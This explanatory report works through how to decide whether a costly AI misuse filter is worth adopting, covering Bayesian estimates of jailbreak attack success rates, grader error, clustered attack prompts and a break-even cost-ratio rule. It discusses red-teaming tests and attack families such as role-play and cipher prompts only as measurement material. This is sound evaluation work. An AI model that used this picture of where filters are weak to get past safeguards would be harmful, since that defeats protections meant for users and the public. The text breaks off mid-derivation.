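# Deciding whether a costly AI safety mitigation is worth adopting: the probability of a meaningful risk reduction and the break-even cost ratio

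## The decision and what it requires

A safety mitigation is a measure meant to make a harmful event less likely. Developers of large AI models use many, including filters that block dangerous requests, training that teaches a model to refuse them, and outside audits before release. Every mitigation has a cost, which may be money, computing power, delay, or legitimate requests that go unanswered. A developer has to decide whether a mitigation is worth its cost, and a regulator considering whether to require it faces much the same decision. Tests usually leave it uncertain how much the mitigation reduces the risk, and nobody can say exactly what the harm would cost.

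Misuse filters are the easiest case to picture. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one for Anthropic's Claude models. It uses two classifiers, which are models trained to sort text, here into harmful and harmless. One reads what the user types and the other reads what the model writes back. The test used prompts from earlier red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards. With only its ordinary safety training, the model gave a harmful response to about 14% of these attempts. The input classifier alone reduced this attack success rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. But an improved version of the filter also wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic, or one request in 57. A year later, the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Both filters stop most attacks, but someone who found the first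 refusal rate too high could reasonably accept the second.

A fall from 14% to 0.5% is clearly real even without statistics, but a smaller fall can be harder to judge. In an invented example, a developer sends 100 attack prompts to its model and gets 14 harmful responses, then sends another 100 with a new filter switched on and gets 8. The filter would raise the computing cost of every conversation and turn away some chemistry students and security engineers with legitimate questions. The developer has to decide whether to adopt it.

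### Two answers that do not settle it

A common approach is to test whether the fall is statistically significant. The usual test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the filter did nothing. By convention, a result is significant when the p-value is below 0.05. For 14 against 8 harmful responses it is about 0.18, so a developer who follows the convention drops the filter. If the developer had instead sent 20,000 prompts without a filter and 20,000 with one, and measured rates of 14% and 13%, the p-value would be about 0.003, and a much weaker filter would pass.

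Neither verdict reflects the filter's cost. If the first filter cost almost nothing to run, a probable six-point fall would be a good reason to use it, whether or not the fall was statistically significant. If the second doubled the computing bill, a near-certain one-point fall might be a poor reason to use it. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) sets out the American Statistical Association's position that policy decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, and that significance does not measure the size or importance of an effect. According to the later *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, a response to calls to drop significance tests altogether, the tests remain important tools when properly applied. That is compatible with the complaint here, because a good test can show that a filter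 probably has an effect, but the developer still has to find out whether the effect is worth paying for.

The opposite answer, that any reduction in risk is worth having, is correct only if the mitigation costs nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that safety is easy if it is the only goal, since an AI system that nobody builds does no harm, but then nobody gets its benefits either. On a smaller scale, a second filter behind the first will probably catch a few more attacks, and a third a few more again, so a rule of accepting any reduction gives no reason to stop adding filters. The rule can even be bad for safety, because a team that spends its budget on a fourth filter cannot spend it on something that works better.

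Some harms may well be so terrible that even a tiny reduction in risk justifies an expensive mitigation. But anyone who makes this claim about a harm is already comparing the cost of the mitigation with the cost of the harm, and so accepts that the comparison matters.

### Probability, belief and loss

To make the comparison, the developer first has to specify which event it is worried about, and over what period. The event could be the model giving a harmful response to a particular attack prompt, or it could be the far rarer case of somebody using the model to poison people this year. Safety tests measure the first kind of event, but the harm people fear comes from the second, and drawing conclusions about the second from the first takes a good deal of further argument. Until that argument is made, the event in the filter example is a successful attack prompt.

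The *risk reduction*, written Δ, is the probability of the event without the mitigation minus its probability with it. It is negative if the mitigation makes matters worse. The developer never observes Δ directly. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution expressing what it believed before the test, and updates this with the data to get a *posterior*, which expresses what it should believe afterwards. Suppose the developer initially treats every attack success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, both with and without the filter. After 14 harmful responses in 100 without the filter and 8 in 100 with it, the posterior for Δ centres on about 6 percentage points. A 95% *credible interval*, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability given the prior and the data, runs from about −3 to +15 points. The probability that the filter helps at all is about 91%.

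That last figure comes from the same data as the p-value of 0.18. The posterior odds are ten to one that the filter helps, so "not significant" here does not mean "no effect". There is still about a 9% chance that the filter does nothing useful or slightly backfires, and a decision rule has to take that into account.

People often confuse absolute and relative risk reduction. The *absolute* risk reduction is the difference between the two risks, here 14% minus 8%, or 6 percentage points. The *relative* risk reduction is that difference divided by the starting risk, here 6 out of 14, or 43%. The relative figure usually sounds better, but it doesn't show what the starting risk was.

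| Probability without the filter | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 in 100 | 43% | 6 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | about 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 43% | about 4 in 10,000,000 |

The harm a mitigation prevents depends on the absolute reduction in risk, but relative reductions are useful for applying a result from one setting to another. Doctors routinely use them this way. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) assume that most treatments cut risk by the same proportion in high-risk and low-risk patients. This assumption is less reliable for misuse filters, because a determined attacker will search for prompts that the filter misses.

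The *expected loss* of a choice is the average of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a harmful event has a 2% chance of happening this year and would cost 50 million dollars. Without a mitigation, the expected loss is 2% of 50 million, or 1 million dollars. A mitigation that halves the probability reduces this to 500,000 dollars, but the developer has to add the price of the mitigation, which it pays whether or not the event happens. If the price is 200,000 dollars, the expected loss with the mitigation is 700,000 dollars, so adopting it is the better choice. If the same mitigation costs 800,000 dollars, the expected loss is 1.3 million dollars, and the developer does better to skip it.

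The expected loss of 700,000 dollars is an average that no actual year will match, because the event either happens or it doesn't. Choosing by expected loss means treating a 2% chance of losing 50 million dollars as being as bad as losing 1 million for certain. A small company might sensibly refuse to do this if losing 50 million would bankrupt it.

### What counts as a mitigation

This report defines a mitigation by its purpose, as a measure *meant* to reduce the probability of harm. Some writers define it by its result instead. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing catastrophic AI risks, defines a mitigation as something that lowers expected loss. That works for describing scenarios, but it doesn't help someone who is still deciding, because they don't yet know whether the measure lowers the loss.

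Misuse filters, refusal training and limits on who may use a model all fit the definition of a mitigation fairly clearly. Extra red-teaming fits it only when it leads to a fix. If testers find a phrasing that gets past the filter and the developer fixes the flaw, the harmful event becomes less likely. If they find nothing, the testing changes only the developer's beliefs about how dangerous the model is.

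The literature treats testing both as a way to reduce risk and as a way to assess it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, includes independent audits before release among its risk-reducing measures, and between 62% and 87% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that these audits would be effective. In the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, model evaluations are a way of assessing risk, and providers are separately asked to keep checking whether their mitigations work. A developer deciding whether another month of red-teaming is worth the money needs to value the repairs and the evidence separately, because evidence is worth paying for only when it could change a decision.

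### Two candidate rules and their history

Two rules can turn a posterior into a decision. Both use the mitigation cost C, which is everything the developer gives up by adopting the mitigation, and the harm cost H, which is the loss if the event happens, measured in the same unit as C.

- **The probability rule:** adopt if the probability that Δ is at least δ, the smallest reduction worth having, reaches a chosen threshold γ.
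- **The cost-ratio rule:** adopt if C/H is below the break-even cost ratio, the value at which adopting and skipping have equal expected loss.

The probability rule does not include cost, although cost ought to influence the choice of both δ and γ. In the 100-prompt example, the probability of at least a two-point fall is about 81%, and the probability of at least a five-point fall is a little under 60%. With γ at 80%, the filter therefore passes if δ is two points and fails if δ is five. The cost-ratio rule includes costs explicitly and needs only their ratio. A developer who cannot estimate the cost of a disaster may still be confident that it would be more than a thousand times the cost of the filter.

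The idea behind the cost-ratio rule comes from weather forecasting. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the cost-loss model to a 1922 paper by Ångström. In this model, somebody can pay C to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and lose L if it comes. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that the cheapest policy over many such decisions is to protect whenever the probability of bad weather is higher than C/L. Richardson gives real ratios of 0.125 for gritting roads in winter and 0.03 for drying raisins. The road authority should therefore grit once the chance of ice passes 12.5%, and the raisin grower should act once the chance of bad weather passes 3%, even though in both cases the bad weather is still unlikely.

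Two features of the weather model are hard to apply to AI safety mitigations. In the model, protection removes the whole loss, while a misuse filter only makes the loss less likely. Frost also recurs every winter, so losses average out over many years. Carter notes that an operator with little capital, who might not survive a run of losses, would take protective measures more often than the long-run rule would require.

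Medicine has a similar rule for treating patients before the diagnosis is certain. In Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, as Djulbegovic and colleagues present it, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient and the harm is what it does to a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of running another test first, a choice AI developers will recognise. Testing is worthwhile only in a middle band of probabilities, where the doctor is not sure enough either to treat or to send the patient home.

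Djulbegovic and colleagues also derive a version of the threshold model for preventive treatment. It fits a misuse filter more closely because the drug, like the filter, lowers a risk without eliminating it. The patient should take the drug if the risk without it is greater than the harm of treatment divided by the relative risk reduction. For example, a drug that halves the risk of a clot and causes an equally serious bleed in 1% of patients is worth taking if the risk of a clot without it is above 2%. They acknowledge that doctors have made little use of the threshold model, partly because its thresholds have looked implausibly far from those at which doctors actually act.

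The version that best fits the AI problem comes from political science. Akisato Suzuki's *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2022), first circulated in 2020, deals with policies that may make an undesirable event less likely. Its main example is whether sending peacekeepers to a district makes local fighting less likely to continue. Suzuki objects to significance testing for much the same reason given above, that recommending a policy without considering its relative cost amounts to assuming it is always cost-effective. The model takes the posterior for the policy's effect, including the part where the policy backfires, and computes roughly how high the ratio of policy cost to event cost can go before doing nothing becomes the better choice. It therefore provides the quantities both rules use, the probability of a large enough effect and the break-even ratio.

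Suzuki's other two examples concern sudden cuts in foreign aid and public support for peace agreements. Using the model on AI mitigations applies a method from conflict research and is not an established practice among AI developers. In the passage that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) presents alongside the companies' own safety frameworks, the EU Code asks for mitigations that keep systemic risks "acceptable". This limits the risk that remains but doesn't specify how much a developer should pay to lower it further. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could estimate the risk from an AI assistant before and after adding safeguards, in units such as expected deaths per year or financial damage. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives the expected harm that the safeguards prevent, which a developer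 could compare directly with their cost.

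## Estimating the mitigation's effect from safety tests

Both decision rules start from the posterior for Δ. The 100-prompt test gave a very wide posterior, so suppose the developer runs a larger test, again with invented numbers. Of 1,000 attack attempts on the model without the filter, 100 succeed, and of another 1,000 with the filter, 70 succeed. Assume for now that every response is graded correctly and that the attempts are independent, meaning that one attempt's success doesn't change the chance that another succeeds.

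### From counts to a posterior

For the attack success rate in each arm of the test, the developer again starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This uniform prior belongs to the Beta family of distributions. A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a and b grow, and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Updating takes only addition, because the developer adds the number of successful attacks to a and the number of failed ones to b:

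- Without the filter: Beta(1 + 100, 1 + 900) = Beta(101, 901), with mean 10.1%.
- With the filter: Beta(1 + 70, 1 + 930) = Beta(71, 931), with mean 7.1%.

The mean of Δ is the difference between the two means, about 0.030, or 3 percentage points. For the standard deviation, the variance of a Beta distribution with mean μ is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1), and the variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances:

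√(0.1008 × 0.8992/1003 + 0.0709 × 0.9291/1003) ≈ 0.0125

The developer can use simulation to estimate the probability of a reduction of any given size. It draws a random value from each Beta distribution, subtracts the second from the first, repeats this many thousands of times, and calculates the fraction of differences that are at least that size. The probability that the filter lowers the attack success rate at all is about 0.99. The probability that it lowers the rate by at least two percentage points is about 0.79, and by at least five points about 0.05.

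Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend this procedure for small tests of language models. Textbook error bars assume that an average over many trials follows a bell curve, and they are too narrow in small samples. In simulated tests with 100 questions, textbook intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If no attack succeeds, the textbook interval has zero width, as if the true rate were known exactly. With 1,000 attempts and success rates near 10%, the two methods give almost the same answer, but the simulation is preferable here because it produces the probabilities needed for the decision.

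### How much the prior matters

Uniform priors on the two arms' attack success rates imply a rather strange belief about Δ. They give a 64% chance that the filter moves the attack success rate by more than 20 points, and an even chance that it makes matters worse. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) argues that a uniform prior is often unreasonable because evaluators usually have some idea of how a model will perform. The prior has little effect in the running example, since it is equivalent to adding one successful and one failed attempt to the 1,000 real ones in each arm. It would matter far more in a test with no successes, a case covered in the discussion of red-teaming.

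A developer may have good reason to doubt that a mitigation has a large effect. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, says that a sceptical prior can be appropriate when closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to be more than a small improvement on an old one. The same reasoning seems to apply to a fifth safety filter built on the same principle as four that had disappointing results.

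Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, gives a sceptical prior for the odds ratio, which is the odds of the event with the treatment divided by the odds without it. (A 10% success rate is odds of 1 to 9.) The prior for the logarithm of this ratio is a normal distribution centred on zero, meaning no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.355. This implies a 95% chance that the treatment changes the odds by less than a factor of two in either direction. Applying this prior to the filter lowers the mean reduction from 3 points to about 2.5, and the probability of at least a two-point reduction from 0.79 to just under 0.7. The probability of any reduction stays above 0.98.

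Priors can also raise the probability of a meaningful reduction. Suppose the developer tested an earlier version of the filter, again with 1,000 attempts per arm, and attack successes fell from 100 to 50. It decides to count each old attempt as a fifth of a new one, a method the FDA guidance calls power priors. The old test then adds 20 successes and 180 failures to the arm without the filter, and 10 successes and 190 failures to the arm with it. The probability of at least a two-point reduction rises from 0.79 to 0.88, although the new test's results haven't changed. A developer can inflate this probability by including a favorable old test and leaving out an unfavorable one. The FDA therefore asks companies to justify any such borrowing, describe the evidence they left out, and show how they avoided choosing evidence selectively.

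Researchers disagree about how informative the priors should be. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors, partly because a more specific prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias. Luettgau and colleagues prefer that evaluators state what they know through mildly informative priors that data can easily override, because outsiders can then criticise the choice. For a decision about a mitigation, it seems best to run the analysis under several priors and see whether the decision changes. Tanboga treats a conclusion that holds under sceptical, optimistic and pessimistic priors as resting on the data. In the running example, the decision would be the same under each prior if the developer required a 60% chance of a two-point reduction, but not if it required 75%.

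### Errors by automated graders

Reading 2,000 responses by hand is slow, so developers commonly have another AI model grade them. Such a grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two produce a biased result:

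measured rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

A developer who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve this equation for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Suppose the grader in the running example has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. The measured rates of 10% and 7% then correspond to true rates of about 7.6% and 4.3%, a reduction of 3.3 points. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in both arms, most of the error cancels when the developer subtracts one measured rate from the other, and the measured reduction of 3 points slightly understates the filter's effect.

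The measured reduction can mislead when the grader's error rates differ between the arms. A filter often replaces a long, evasive answer with a short refusal, which a grader may recognise as harmless much more easily. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses without the filter but only 1% with it, the true rates are 7.6% and 6.4%, a reduction of only 1.2 points. Grader error then accounts for more than half of the measured effect. This is a realistic concern because the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists length, style and particular keywords among the features that sway automated graders, and a filter can change all of them.

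Real graders can be much worse than the one in this example. *SARSteer* (2025) describes a method for making AI models that take audio input refuse harmful requests. When people checked 500 verdicts from the paper's automated grader, they found that it had flagged 43 of the 314 responses they considered safe and missed 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe. A grader that flags 14% of safe responses would be useless in the running example, where the measured rate without the filter is only 10%. *SARSteer* argues that the method's true benefit is larger than the measured one because nearly all the grader's errors overstate the danger, but this follows only if the grader raises false alarms at least as often with the method as without it.

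Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that measuring a grader's errors on one model and using the same correction for another could give a confident estimate of the difference between them with the wrong sign. This was in a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions, where the sum of one grader's sensitivity and specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. (A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.) *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a comparison of attacks on safeguards, where the attack that looked most successful in the raw grades came last after a correction for false alarms.

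A developer should therefore have people check a sample of responses from each arm separately. The sample has to be fairly large, because checking 500 harmless responses estimates a 3% false-alarm rate only to within about 1.5 points either way, half the size of the effect in the running example. Running the same grader again is a poor substitute, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings by one grader carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. To include the remaining uncertainty in the posterior, the developer can give each arm's sensitivity and specificity separate Beta distributions, draw from those as well, and use the draws to correct each simulated success rate before subtracting one arm's rate from the other's.

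### Attempts that resemble one another

So far we have assumed that attempts are independent, but in most real tests they aren't. Testers often write one attack and then produce dozens of variants. If one variant gets past the filter, the others are more likely to get past it too, so the hundredth variant adds much less information than the first.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey research, the *design effect*:

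design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the average number of attempts in a group of similar attempts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If ρ is 0, the attempts are independent, and if it is 1, every attempt in a group has the same outcome. With 25 attempts per group and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 1,000 attempts in each arm carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. The mean reduction stays at 3 points, but the standard deviation grows by a factor of the square root of 3.4, from 0.0125 to about 0.023.

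| Reduction in attack success rate | Probability, independent attempts | Probability, design effect of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| At least 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| At least 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The value in the last row rises because more uncertainty makes both surprisingly good and surprisingly bad results more plausible. Adding the sceptical prior as well lowers the probability of at least a two-point reduction to about one half, so the filter looks less promising after two fairly modest changes in assumptions.

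Kaur warns that dividing the sample size by the design effect is only an approximation. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each group of attempts its own success rate and estimates how much these rates vary.

ρ depends heavily on how testers build the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a ρ of about 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. With 100 maths problems drawn from ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score about half the time. Those are tests of ability, and attack prompts may behave differently. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, tested attack prompts, but only on two small open models. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number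 of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. A design effect of 3.4 is therefore plausible for a misuse test, but a developer would do better to estimate ρ from its own earlier tests. It would also do better to spend its budget on new kinds of attack before more variants of old ones.

The estimate is more precise if the developer sends the same 1,000 prompts to the model with and without the filter, because differences in difficulty between prompts then cancel out. Suppose all 70 prompts that succeeded with the filter were among the 100 that succeeded without it. The filter then stopped 30 attacks and let through no new ones, and the probability of at least a two-point reduction rises from 0.79 to about 0.97. The developer needs to record the result for each prompt to get this benefit, because the totals of 100 and 70 don't show which prompts succeeded both times.

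Paired tests still have the grouping problem, because a filter may work well on one family of attacks and badly on another. For these tests, ρ is the correlation between the differences within a group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) computed design effects this way for nine pairs of models on a large question benchmark. The median was 1.88, but one pair had a design effect of 31.5.

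### Hierarchical models

The design effect summarizes all the grouping in one number, while a hierarchical model represents each level of it. Each attempt belongs to a prompt, each prompt belongs to a family of attacks, and the developer may have tested several models. *HiBayES*, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian models with this structure. In its simplest example, the number of successes in each group follows a binomial distribution with that group's own success rate. Each group's log-odds of success come from a shared normal distribution, and the software estimates the mean and spread of that distribution from all the groups together.

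As a result, each group's estimate is a compromise between its own data and the average of all the groups. Suppose the developer has 400 role-play attacks but only ten that hide the request in a cipher. If two of the ten succeed, the raw rate of 20% is very uncertain, so the model will pull the estimate towards the rate for the other attacks. The estimate for role-play attacks will hardly change. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, and it helps most when data are scarce. Scarce data are common in tests of AI agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement.

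Luettgau and colleagues show the difference this makes in an evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude got about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right. An average over all the questions would be about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two groups, with much more uncertainty. The average for a misuse test would be skewed in the same way if most of its prompts came from one easily blocked family. Weighting every family equally is still an assumption, though, and real attackers may not divide their attempts equally.

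In another example, the Institute ran four models on an agent benchmark with only ten repeats per task. The models always solved some tasks and never solved others, so an ordinary binomial model fitted poorly and a beta-binomial one fitted better. Tests of a filter will probably show the same pattern, with some attacks that nearly always work and many that never do.

Partial pooling assumes that attack families are similar enough for results from one to inform estimates for the others. If a filter stops nearly all role-play attacks but hardly any ciphers, and the test contains only a few ciphers, partial pooling will overstate how well the filter stops ciphers. This is dangerous in safety work because attackers will look for such weaknesses. Developers should report separate results for each family alongside the pooled estimate, and run more attempts in any family where the filter looks weak.

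The HiBayES paper compares two models by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap, and treats a partial overlap as inconclusive. A developer should avoid this shortcut. In the running example, the interval for the attack success rate runs from about 8.2% to 12% without the filter and from about 5.5% to 8.7% with it. These intervals overlap slightly, yet there is a 99% probability that the filter helps. The posterior for the difference gives this probability directly, and a hierarchical model can produce that posterior too.

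Hierarchical modelling has some official support in the United States as well. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses closely related models to separate the sources of variation in benchmark results and to estimate each question's difficulty.

### Rare harms need larger tests

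The running example has a fairly high attack success rate, which makes changes easy to detect. Kaur considered a mitigation that halves a lower rate of harmful responses, from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a significance test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per arm, or 4,670 if the test also allows for the mitigation making matters worse. The eight widely used test suites that Kaur reviewed contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Their chance of detecting the halving, known as their *power*, ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, two of the best-known collections of attack prompts.

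These figures assume independent prompts. With a design effect of 3.4, the required number of prompts would rise from 3,679 to about 12,500. Not all eight suites were designed to estimate a mitigation's effect on safety. The smallest, XSTest, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so its low power here is little evidence of how well it measures those refusals.

The shortage of data that lowers a significance test's power also makes the posterior less certain. Suppose an evaluator runs AdvBench's 520 prompts in each arm and gets 5 harmful responses without the mitigation and 3 with it, close to the expected counts if the mitigation halves a 1% rate. With uniform priors, the probability that the mitigation helps at all is about 0.75. That might be enough to justify a very cheap mitigation, but the developer will probably want more evidence before adopting an expensive one.

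### What an evaluator has to publish

A developer that reports only "the filter reduced attacks by 30%" gives a regulator no way to check any of this. The 30% could come from 100 and 70 successes in 1,000 attempts, or from 10 and 7 in 100, and the posteriors are very different. To let others recompute the posterior and try their own assumptions, an evaluator needs to publish:

- **The counts.** This means the exact number of attempts and successes in each arm, and what counts as an attempt. When a tester adapts each prompt to the last response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one attempt, however many prompts it contains.
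- **The grouping.** Others need to know which attempts share a prompt, a template or an attack family, and whether both arms used the same prompts. A table with one row per attempt is best. Failing that, the evaluator can give the group sizes and an estimate of ρ.
- **The grading.** The evaluator should describe the scoring rule and the grader, and give the results of human checks separately for each arm, including how many harmful and harmless responses people checked and how many of each the grader got wrong.
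- **The statistical model.** This covers the priors with the reasons for them, the results under other reasonable priors, and the code. For models that rely on simulation, it also includes the checks that the simulation worked properly.
- **The test conditions.** These include the versions of the model and the filter, the filter's settings, and how the testers chose their attacks.

Current practice falls well short of this. In nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none that gave the information on grouping. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore estimate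 how many prompts were dangerous, but not how often a user would have received a dangerous answer.

Developers who worry that publishing the attacks would help attackers can leave out the prompt text and give each prompt and attack family an anonymous label. Recomputing the posterior requires only the outcomes and the groups.

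## Deriving the break-even cost ratio

The cost-ratio rule comes from comparing two expected losses. Write R₀ for the probability of the harmful event without the mitigation and R₁ for its probability with it, so that Δ = R₀ − R₁. A developer that skips the mitigation has an expected loss of H × R₀, and one that adopts it has an expected loss of C + H × R₁. Adopting is better when

C + H × R₁ < H × R₀

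Subtracting H × R₁ from both sides and dividing by H gives

C/H < R₀ − R₁ = Δ

The developer doesn't know Δ, so it averages over the posterior. Since H is a fixed number, the average of H × Δ is just H times the average of Δ, and the condition becomes

C/H < posterior mean of Δ

The break-even cost ratio is therefore the posterior mean of Δ. In the running example, where attack successes fell from 100 to 70 in 1,000 attempts, it is about 0.030. The filter is worth adopting if it costs less than 3% of what the harm would cost.

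C and H must be measured on the same basis. The event in the running example is a successful attack attempt, so both are costs per attempt. If a successful attack did 50 dollars of harm on average, the filter would be worth up to 1.50 dollars per attempt. But the filter also runs on conversations that aren't attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the break-even cost is only 0.15 cents per conversation.

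Health economists use the same rule in a different form. They calculate a treatment's net benefit by valuing each unit of its effect at a fixed price and subtracting the treatment's cost. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* (2018) argues that the choice between two treatments should depend only on their mean net benefits, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. If Δ is the mitigation's effect and H is the price per unit of effect, the mitigation's net benefit is H × Δ − C, which is positive on average exactly when C/H is below the mean of Δ.

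### Why a wider posterior gives the same answer

When the attack attempts resembled one another, the standard deviation of Δ nearly doubled and the probability that the filter helps at all fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The mean of Δ stayed at 3 points, so the break-even cost ratio stayed at 0.030.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose H is 1,000 dollars and C is 20 dollars. If the developer is sure that the mitigation lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, adopting it prevents 30 dollars of expected harm at a cost of 20 dollars, for a net gain of 10 dollars. If the reduction is instead equally likely to be 0 or 6 percentage points, the developer either loses 20 dollars or gains 40 dollars, so the average gain is still 10 dollars.

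*Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (2025) gives a medical example. A new treatment has a mean cure probability of 0.65 and the standard one 0.55, each with a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard treatment has more than a one-in-four chance of being better, but someone who cares only about the average outcome should still choose the new one.

The rule can lead a developer to adopt a mitigation that will probably increase the risk. Suppose a mitigation has a 90% chance of raising the risk by 1 point and a 10% chance of lowering it by 39 points. Its mean reduction is also 3 points, so its break-even cost ratio is also 0.030. A developer that rejects such a mitigation wants something besides a low expected loss, and a probability threshold is one way to express that.

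The width of the posterior doesn't affect the break-even ratio only under certain assumptions, one of which is that losses add up, so that 1,000 harmful events are exactly 1,000 times as bad as one. This assumption matters because the same unknown Δ applies to every attempt. Over a million attempts, the filter in the running example prevents 30,000 successful attacks on average. The 95% range is roughly 5,000 to 55,000 fewer successes with the narrow posterior, but it runs from about 15,000 more to 75,000 fewer with the wide one. A developer that could not survive the worst of these outcomes has a good reason to care about this difference, which the simple rule leaves out.

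For an event that can happen only once, such as a single catastrophe, the width makes no difference even without that assumption. Because the event either happens or doesn't, a 10% chance known precisely is the same gamble as a set of guesses that average 10%. A cautious developer might want to pay more than the rule allows to avoid the catastrophe, but how much more would depend only on the average probabilities.

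The derivation also treats H as fixed. If a filter stops mostly mild attacks and misses the most dangerous ones, multiplying the average reduction by the average harm overstates the benefit.

Finally, the rule assumes that the developer must choose now. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statistician with a train to catch. One bus reaches the station on time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, with a p-value of 0.6 for the difference. The statistician has to take one of them, and should take the first. Very uncertain data would be a reason to record more journey times for future trips, but not to take the second bus today.

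Vickers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical statistical model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy. In a study of 600 patients, using the model would spare 9 in every 100 men the procedure without missing too many dangerous cancers. Establishing this benefit with a significance test would take four or five times as many patients, and in the meantime doctors would keep doing unnecessary biopsies. Vickers and colleagues would have doctors use the model while researchers gathered more evidence, provided it had the highest expected benefit, even if the data left a clear possibility that it did harm.

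That advice is less convincing when the developer can wait. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (2024), a health service may do better to hold back a new treatment until more evidence arrives if the upfront costs are unrecoverable or the decision is hard to reverse, although patients get the worse treatment in the meantime. A developer can quickly switch off a separate misuse filter if it works poorly, so adopting it on weak evidence risks little. Retraining the whole model on weak evidence is riskier because the developer can't get the computing time back.

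### Suzuki's loss function

Suzuki starts from the same comparison of expected losses but measures the mitigation's effect in log odds. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 10% has log odds of about −2.2 and 50% has log odds of zero. They are convenient because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for events that either happen or don't, estimates effects on this scale. Adding any number to the log odds also keeps the probability between 0 and 1.

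With the report's symbols for the two costs, the loss function is

expected loss = C × I + H × logit⁻¹(b + I × (pθ⁻ + qθ⁺))

- I is 1 if the decision-maker adopts the policy and 0 if not.
- b is the log odds of the event without the policy.
- logit⁻¹ turns log odds back into a probability, using the formula logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
- θ⁻ is the average of the *intended* effects, those that lower the risk by at least some chosen minimum, and p is the posterior probability of an effect in that range.
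- θ⁺ is the average of the *unintended* effects, those that raise the risk by at least some chosen minimum or leave it unchanged, and q is their posterior probability.

If I is 0, the expected loss is H × R₀, where R₀ is the baseline risk. If I is 1, the decision-maker incurs the cost C and the log odds shift by pθ⁻ + qθ⁺.

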